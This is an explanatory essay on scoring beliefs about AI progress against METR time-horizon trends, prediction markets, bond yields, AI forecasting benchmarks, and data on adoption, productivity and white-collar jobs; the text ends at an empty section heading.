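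These errors affect the level of the trend more than its speed. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too long and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too, as could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

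A saturated test can still provide a lower bound. In early 2026, it was reasonable to say that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of at least five hours, but not to extrapolate a trend from an estimate of exactly 12 hours. Measuring longer horizons requires harder tasks, which break the continuity of the trend. In March, Cotra thought the January forecast of 24 hours already looked much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to the forecast but on different tasks. A forecast about time horizons therefore needs resolution criteria that name the task set.

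### Capability indices

Another way to deal with saturation is to combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item-response theory, a family of methods that examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. Epoch AI estimates each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty together by finding the values that best explain all the results. Results from systems that have taken both an old test and a new one put the two tests on the same scale, so the index can continue after the old test is saturated.

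In the simplest model of this kind, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. If one step doubles the odds, a system with a 50% chance of succeeding at a task would have a 67% chance after one step, 80% after two and 89% after three. The gains in raw score shrink from 17 points to 13 and then 9, although ability has risen at a constant rate. An index of ability can therefore show steady progress even when raw scores near the ceiling barely rise.

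As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index's drawback is that it has no everyday unit. A layperson can have a view on whether AI can do a day's work on software, but hardly anyone has a view on index points. The index is more useful for beliefs about speed, such as whether progress is slowing down.

### Evidence that progress sped up

The time horizon data suggest faster growth after 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from changes in the tasks, since METR's January update alone shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. But METR's old tasks also showed faster growth, with a doubling time of 109 days for models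 since 2024, compared with 196 over the long run.

Whether progress accelerated again in late 2025 is harder to judge. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic. On a capability index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. This estimate uses both public and unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

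The two readings lead to different forecasts, because a single jump raises the trend line once without changing its slope, while a faster pace widens the gap with the old trend every month. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

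From METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI itself is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One can reproduce this figure from METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.24 for METR's lower figure of 1.3 and 2.6 for its upper figure of 3. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on where in this range the true value lies.

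### Whether the tasks are the right ones

A precise trend can still measure the wrong thing. One worry is contamination, where a system has seen the test or its answers during training and so scores higher than its ability warrants. About 15% of the tasks in METR's January set are public. When METR recalculated without them, most 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5–10%.

Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its time horizon fell 40%, to just over seven hours. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the model also did well on other tasks of the same type. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect estimates near the top of the range. Contamination therefore seems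 unlikely to explain the overall trend, but it is still a reason to prefer private tests.

A more serious objection is about which tasks get into a benchmark. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program could score every task in METR's original set. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, works best on such tasks. AI companies can therefore train most effectively on the kind of work that is easiest to benchmark, and progress there may be faster than elsewhere. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a major success, but it too is in a field where a program can verify the answer.

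METR accepts much of this. It found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also warns that the people it times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced team member could.

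*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The 46% completion rate suggests that the 50% horizon for this work is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. That ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different systems and different tasks.

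Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% success. Converting index scores into METR horizons gave the best systems of 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The conversion probably accounts for part of the gap. METR's public models reached 27 hours only at 50% success, so an 80% horizon nearly as long looks too high even for tidy tasks.

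Naam discusses several replies. The index may be the wrong basis for the conversion, and Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies. Some internal tasks may also be impossible as assigned. If 15% of them were, a system would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its 80% horizon look very short. These replies could account for a good part of the difference in level. They don't fully explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but it provides evidence about the speed of progress on real work that a benchmark can't.

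### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November report included open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a story in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested.

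However, performance on the harder-to-score tasks is improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". So AI still lags where judgement is needed, but the gap can narrow. These ratings rank models without measuring how far apart they are, so no one can calculate a doubling time from the two of them. Matt Putz, a co-author of the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

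Defenders of the trend can also point to METR's follow-up work, which found similar exponential growth in other domains, from very different levels. That supports using the trend for the direction and rough speed of progress beyond software, but not applying one domain's horizon to another, since METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some domains, human time may not be a useful measure at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and another group's work on a broad range of economic tasks, both of which found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and how likely an AI system is to succeed at it.

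### Beliefs that a trend can score

The belief that AI has stopped improving can be scored against these trends with some confidence, at least for software. Even in the slowest of METR's fits, horizons more than triple every year, and neither the timing errors nor the choice of curve comes close to removing the growth. It was also wrong to believe in late 2026 that AI couldn't complete any programming task that takes a person a full day, though the same data gave little support to the belief that AI could do such tasks reliably.

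Critics can also use trends to score near-term forecasts on the same kind of task, as long as they use a range. Starting from 27 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 89 hours in November 2027, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 272. A layperson who expects 150 hours is within that range, so there is no good reason to mark the answer down for missing either end. One who expects 35 hours is predicting a sharp slowdown, which could happen, but the person would need a reason from outside the past data.

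A belief that AI lacks judgement, or that nobody should leave it unsupervised, should be scored against evidence from tasks that require judgement or unsupervised work. Trends in automatically scored tests can't show that such a belief is wrong. They are even less suitable for scoring beliefs about jobs or economic growth, because benchmark gains may be slow to appear in workplace output.

Predicting a date for artificial general intelligence from these trends also requires an assumption about how long a horizon is enough. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many tasks that take people a month. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that horizon on METR's tasks in September 2027 at the faster rate and in the middle of 2028 at the slower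 one. People who agree on those dates could still disagree about when AI will be able to run a company.

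## Prediction markets, asset prices and AI forecasters

A market can turn that kind of disagreement into a single number. Its traders have money at stake, and anyone who thinks the number is wrong can try to profit by trading against it.

### From trades to a probability

On exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives the standard reading, in which a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying at that price. Someone who thinks it is 50% expects to gain 10 cents by paying 40 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance.

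That balance needn't match the traders' average belief. Suppose all traders have the same budget and spend it on whichever side they think is underpriced. At 60 cents, a dollar buys 1.67 "yes" contracts or 2.5 "no" contracts. Each "yes" needs a matching "no", so the market balances when 60% of traders buy "yes". We then know only that 60% of them put the chance above 60% and the rest put it below, so their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. Manski published this result in 2006 and also worked out similar limits for yes-or-no polls. Real traders usually bet more when they think the price is further off, which brings it closer to their average belief, though wealthier traders still influence it more.

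Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, state probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading contracts. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and for numerical questions it averages users' full probability distributions. Accurate forecasting doesn't seem to require betting money. In randomised comparisons on geopolitical questions, the best polls of this kind, combined with the best pooling methods, were often at least as accurate as prediction markets. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) also reports an experiment from more than 20 years ago that contradicted the claim that markets need real money.

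### A million resolved questions

In October 2026, *PNAS* published an unusually large test of these platforms. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. The data covered ten years and 12 subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. According to the paper's summary, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time.

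The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, emphasises that calibration appeared early, while information was still scarce. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), calibration was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts later became more accurate mainly through refinement, as participants got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. An early price can therefore be well calibrated and still contain little information about the event.

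Good overall calibration can also hide errors in particular subjects. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. Suppose 1,000 technology contracts and 1,000 election contracts are all priced at 40 cents. If 350 of the technology events and 450 of the election events happen, the combined rate is 40%, which matches the price, even though the technology prices were five points too high and the election prices five points too low.

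The technology result may be compatible with the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, because technology is a broad category and the two findings may concern different kinds of question. Contracts often ask whether a company will do something by a deadline, while the forecasts that proved too low were mostly about benchmark scores. People can expect products too early and still underestimate what those products will be able to do. So the *PNAS* result is a reason to be wary of a high price on a contract for an AI launch date, but it doesn't justify discounting every optimistic belief about AI.

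Other studies also find that calibration depends on the kind of contract. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket were often too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied. On Kalshi, this bias was stronger in larger political trades. Subject, time remaining and trade size together accounted for 87.3% of the variation in calibration between groups of Kalshi contracts, and 71.5% in groups left out of the fit. The researchers conclude that users shouldn't treat a raw price as a probability without considering its context.

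Combining a price with other forecasts may also help. In a comparison published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), superforecasters beat Polymarket, but a mix weighted 60% to the superforecasters and 40% to Polymarket beat both. The price evidently contained information that the superforecasters hadn't used.

A million forecasts provide less evidence about distant AI questions than one might expect, because many contracts depend on the same events and a study of resolved questions can't include one about 2040. But the price of a heavily traded contract is a good benchmark for a belief about a clearly defined event in the next few months, especially if the critic adjusts for the market's usual bias on that subject.

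### Why distant AI questions suit markets badly

Consider a contract that pays $1 in 14 years if AI has reached some milestone, and suppose the chance is 50%. Its expected payment is 50 cents, but a trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay only:

0.50 / 1.05¹⁴ ≈ $0.25

Someone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by half. The opposite contract would also be worth 25 cents, but exchanges generally issue "yes" and "no" contracts in pairs backed by $1, so the two prices have to add up to about $1. If both cost 25 cents, anyone could buy the pair for 50 cents and redeem it for a dollar. But at 50 cents each, a buyer needs to be about 99% sure to match the 5% return available elsewhere. Only people who are almost certain that the milestone will be reached, or that it won't be, have a reason to trade, so the price reflects little of what anyone in between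 believes.

Discounting can distort shorter contracts too. Suppose an unlikely AI event trades at 8 cents when its true chance is 2%. A trader can bet against it by paying 92 cents for a contract with an expected payment of 98 cents, a gain of 6.5%. That beats 5% interest if the contract ends in a year, but over two years it is only 3.2% a year. Traders may therefore leave the price too high, which could explain part of the platforms' bias on technology.

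An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' deposits, as some have done. Interest doesn't solve a problem specific to transformative AI, where the outcome may change how much the winnings are worth. An extra dollar is worth less to traders if AI has made them rich, and it is worthless to them if AI has killed them. Traders who think such outcomes are likely should therefore pay less for a "yes" contract than its probability alone would justify, even if they didn't have to wait for the payout.

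Few people may trade such a contract anyway. Someone who spends a month studying AI timelines can't earn much from a market where a few hundred dollars move the price. Demand for betting also differs from demand for information. According to the magazine Asterisk, a spike in trading in November 2024 came from $400 million bet on Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on Romania's disputed election. Its article finds the two kinds of demand in balance only in monitoring near-term risks such as military strikes and bank failures.

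Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts on scientific questions. When news broke in May 2026 of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, a Polymarket contract implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million in shares traded, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The fall doesn't prove that 19% was unreasonable at the time, but researchers quoted in the article doubt that markets forecast outbreaks well. The article also describes an investigation into a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. Insiders at AI companies could similarly make prices on model releases more accurate shortly before a release, but they can't know what AI will do in 2040.

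Then there is the wording. One of Metaculus's best-known questions, posted in 2020, asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. To qualify, a single system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from instructions
- average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

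These criteria were reasonable signs of generality for a question that needed to be settled without much argument. But the question would stay unresolved if an AI system could do every office job but had no robotic hands, or if it could pass every test but nobody gave it the model car. The resulting date is partly a forecast of robotics and of whether anyone will run the tests, so a layperson's belief about office work shouldn't be scored against it. Letting a panel judge the spirit of the question removes the need for the model car, but brings back the problems of predicting a panel's votes.

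### Interest rates and share prices

Investors also forecast AI indirectly, through what they pay for bonds and shares. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) and developed it further in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect available information.

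A real interest rate is the rate after inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save for that time. If they expect AI to kill them, they have no reason to save for it at all. In both cases they should save less and borrow more today, which pushes real rates up. A standard formula summarises this:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, a *γ* of 1 and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%. It would be 31% if growth were 30%, or 13% if growth stayed at 2% and the yearly risk of extinction were 10%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates were higher in countries where forecasters expected faster long-run growth. Since long-term rates in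 early 2023 were nowhere near 13% or 31%, they concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

The argument is stronger against near-certainty of transformative AI than against a modest probability of it. A 30-year inflation-protected bond keeps its value in every future where AI isn't transformative. If there is a probability *p* that its owner will be dead, or so rich that the final payment is worthless to them, the bond's value today falls by at most a fraction *p*, which raises its yearly rate by at most −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

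| Chance of transformative AI within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.74 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 7.7 percentage points |

Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily move rates by a third of a point, so a critic can't use bonds to show that a layperson's 10% is too high or too low. Someone who gives 90% does disagree with the bond market, if investors have considered the possibility.

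Perhaps they haven't. The usual reply is that anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates will rise. But this trade pays off only if other investors change their minds while money still matters, and the trader may have to wait years and pay to hold the position. People might also do the opposite of what the formula predicts. Workers who expect AI to take their wages have a reason to save more, which would push rates down.

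Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). On average, long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each release persuaded investors that transformative AI was closer. But there were only a few releases, and the reaction depends on what investors had expected, so even a good model could disappoint them.

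AI companies' share prices rise when investors expect more from AI, but they combine the chance of success with the size of the profit. A 10% chance that AI transforms the economy and earns $10 trillion in profits has the same expected value as a 50% chance of $2 trillion in profits, which a successful but fairly ordinary technology could earn.

Faster growth also tends to raise both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them, which push share prices in opposite directions. In the simplest valuation formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and the dividend's growth rate. If AI raises growth from 2% to 4% and the discount rate from 6% to 8%, the gap stays at four points and the price doesn't change. Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers, so low share prices wouldn't show that AI is useless. Later returns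 can test someone's belief that AI shares are overpriced, but today's price can't show whether that person underrates the technology.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts cheaply on almost any question. The main evidence that they forecast well comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions come from forecasting platforms and half from data series such as stock prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, built by Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values from 0.14 to 0.16.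 On the questions from forecasting platforms, Cassi's system was the first publicly named system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute said only "likely". The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the comparison uses a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its complaint about the old human baseline is fair, and the institute has promised a new round.

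Copying is a bigger problem for anyone who wants an independent standard. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score someone would get by submitting that price unchanged. Scores are 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty, and higher is better.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Score |
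|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| The institute's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters each did before the correction. The basic models lack the search tools of the best systems, so their score without the market price isn't a fair estimate of how Cassi's system would score without it. But if an AI forecast resembles the market price, it may add almost nothing to it. A critic who found that both the market and an AI forecaster disagreed with the public might then be counting one opinion twice.

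Metaculus's comparison does more to prevent copying, because it hides the professional forecasters' answers from the AI bots. It compares the pooled forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. The bots would score about −20 if they gave 50% to an outcome that happened and the professionals gave it 61%.

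| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' summer lead was about the difference between 50% and 50.1%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so the lead is no evidence that they were better. The spring result, on 99 questions, had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could still have had a small real advantage. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in earlier seasons as evidence against parity, but that argument predates these results and is now out of date.

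Individual professionals still have an edge. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. So AI forecasters are as good as professionals only if the critic picks the systems with the best records.

Some experienced forecasters have changed their minds about AI. De Neufville thought a year ago that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On 20 August, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which people and AI systems compete directly. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but the leaderboard is public.

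### From months to decades

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. Metaculus's spring questions asked, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. For such questions, the best AI forecasters are about as good a stand-in as a team of professionals. If one of them gives the OpenAI filing a 15% chance and a layperson gives it 80%, the layperson has probably missed something.

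Testing the same systems on distant questions is much harder. A researcher can't fairly ask a model trained in 2026 to forecast 2026 from the viewpoint of 2012, because its training data contain the answers. Waiting doesn't help much, since the system that made a 14-year forecast will be long out of date when the forecast resolves. Human forecasters also have few long-range results, but some of them will still be forecasting when their predictions resolve.

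Expert forecasts can sometimes be corrected using past errors. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows three AI systems' forecasts for six events beside the experts' medians, both as given and adjusted for the experts' pessimism. A similar correction to AI forecasts for 2040 would need a record of errors on forecasts made that far ahead, which the months-long tournaments don't provide.

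AI forecasters don't make vague claims easier to score. An AI system can assign a probability to "AI will transform society", but the number depends on how it interprets the claim. A critic can test this by asking for probabilities on several precise versions, such as a doubling of economic growth or the automation of half of today's office tasks. If the answers range from 10% to 70%, a layperson who gave the vague version 40% hasn't made an identifiable mistake.

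## Adoption, productivity and jobs data

Economic data record what has already happened, so researchers can use them to score beliefs about the present without relying on forecasts. But even a simple question, such as how many companies use AI, has several correct answers.

### Firms, workers and hours

The official US figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% said yes from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The share for the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed summarised.

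Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks whether they use AI in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September. At that rate, 9% in June would have become about 11% by mid-December. The survey showed about 18%, so most of the jump probably came from the new question. For this reason, the writer Dror Poleg plots responses to the two wordings as separate series.

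Most firms are small, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows that weighting firms by number of employees raises the AI adoption rate from 18% to 32%. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures.

| What the survey measured | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 9% | Mid-2025 |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
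| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 5.7% | End of 2025 |

The gap between 41% and 32% probably means that some people use AI at firms that don't report using it, although the surveys cover somewhat different populations.

The figure also depends on how often someone has to use AI to count as a user. If ten people in an office of 100 used a chatbot every day, another 15 once a week and another 15 once a month, the adoption rate would be 40% counting any use, 25% counting at least weekly use, and 10% counting only daily use.

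Hours are a better measure of how much work is done with AI. If the 41% and the 5.7% describe the same workforce, the average user gets help from AI for about 14% of working time, or five to six hours in a 40-hour week. Someone who believes that four in ten people use AI at work is therefore about right, but would be too high by a factor of about seven if they inferred that AI helps with four tenths of the work.

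### Revenue and productivity

OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, but their revenue over the past year was lower, because annualised revenue overstates what a growing company has taken in. A company whose monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December has $24 billion in revenue that year, but its annualised revenue in December is $36 billion.

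Whether revenue has been disappointing depends on what people expected. Superforecasters underestimated the two companies' combined revenue, yet OpenAI's was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections in October, according to a TechCrunch story listed in the AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Revenue is also a poor measure of benefit. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as much, revenue halves.

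Even if all $100 billion had come from American customers, it would be only a third of one per cent of US output, which is about $30 trillion a year.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives 2025 baselines for US productivity growth. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, was growing by 1.94% a year. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, was 0.97% a year. This second figure is a five-year average, so an extra percentage point of growth in 2025 alone would have raised it by only 0.2 points.

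AI's effect might be hard to find in these numbers. The share of work hours with AI assistance rose by about 1.6 percentage points during 2025. If AI made those additional hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by 0.016 × 25%, or 0.4%. That would be a substantial contribution from one technology in one year, but ordinary variation in productivity growth could easily hide it.

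### The missing white-collar jobs

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 growth trend would imply, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Extending that trend to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

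The 1.5 million is the gap between counted white-collar employment and a projection covering about seven years, so it depends on what would have happened without AI. If something unrelated to AI, such as an ageing workforce, would have slowed annual employment growth by 0.2 percentage points, nearly a third of the gap would disappear.

The researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The timing fits both, since white-collar employment started falling in 2023, when far fewer firms used AI than do now. The researchers also found that firms were mostly hiring less rather than laying people off. We would expect this if AI were taking over junior work, but firms also hire less when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people two years earlier.

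Comparisons between industries are more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. This suggests AI played a part, though the same industries may have hired an unusually large number of juniors during the boom, which would raise the average.

But a week after the report on missing jobs, new data showed that the job openings rate rose to 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). The hiring rate held steady, however, so the additional openings had not yet led to more hiring, and one month is too short to show that the decline is over.

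To show that AI caused the shortfall, researchers would need to find that employment fell more where people actually adopted AI. Karger and colleagues review several attempts to test this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that had adopted generative AI. It is hard to see why non-adopters would have cut back just as much if AI was the main cause.

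Studies of wages disagree too. Davis (2026) found that wages in highly exposed sectors hadn't fallen, even though employment there had lagged. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of how people use Claude and found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations. The decline was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners. This pattern is odd if AI is mainly replacing analysts and programmers, which suggests that something else was also slowing low-paid workers' wages.

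### Experiments and company records

Studies inside companies can come closer to showing cause and effect. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced software developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, calls the trial the most credible test of those tools so far.

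The 19% is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026) reported in February that a follow-up experiment had produced unreliable results because many developers refused to take part if they would sometimes have to work without AI. If half of all developers were 50% faster with AI and the other half 10% faster, but the first half stayed away, the experiment would find a 10% gain when the true average was 30%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

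Company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from a company that tracks engineering work, covering 718 firms in the August version. They compared the change in output at firms that adopted AI coding tools with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This isolates the effect of AI if output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because the time firms need for security checks and legal approval varies a lot for reasons unrelated to growth.

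In October, news outlets reported the study as evidence that coding agents produce more code but no more software, including Ars Technica, whose report Slashdot carried in *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). But Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November, using data up to August instead of March and a slightly different set of firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the new results.

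| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished pieces of work | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The August version ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, but the November estimate is above 12%. Better agents, more time to adjust or the change in the sample could each explain the difference. Anyone who scored a layperson's belief against the October headline would have had to change the score a month later. Both versions support the narrower conclusion that finished work grew much less than code.

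Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on jobs. For agents, the August version ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment. Among engineers, it ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the results are compatible with a 10% cut in engineering jobs.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. After adopting all three generations of AI tools, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases of finished software. AI's effect therefore looks six times as large when measured by code changes as when measured by releases. The researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan.

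### Why benchmarks and the economy diverge

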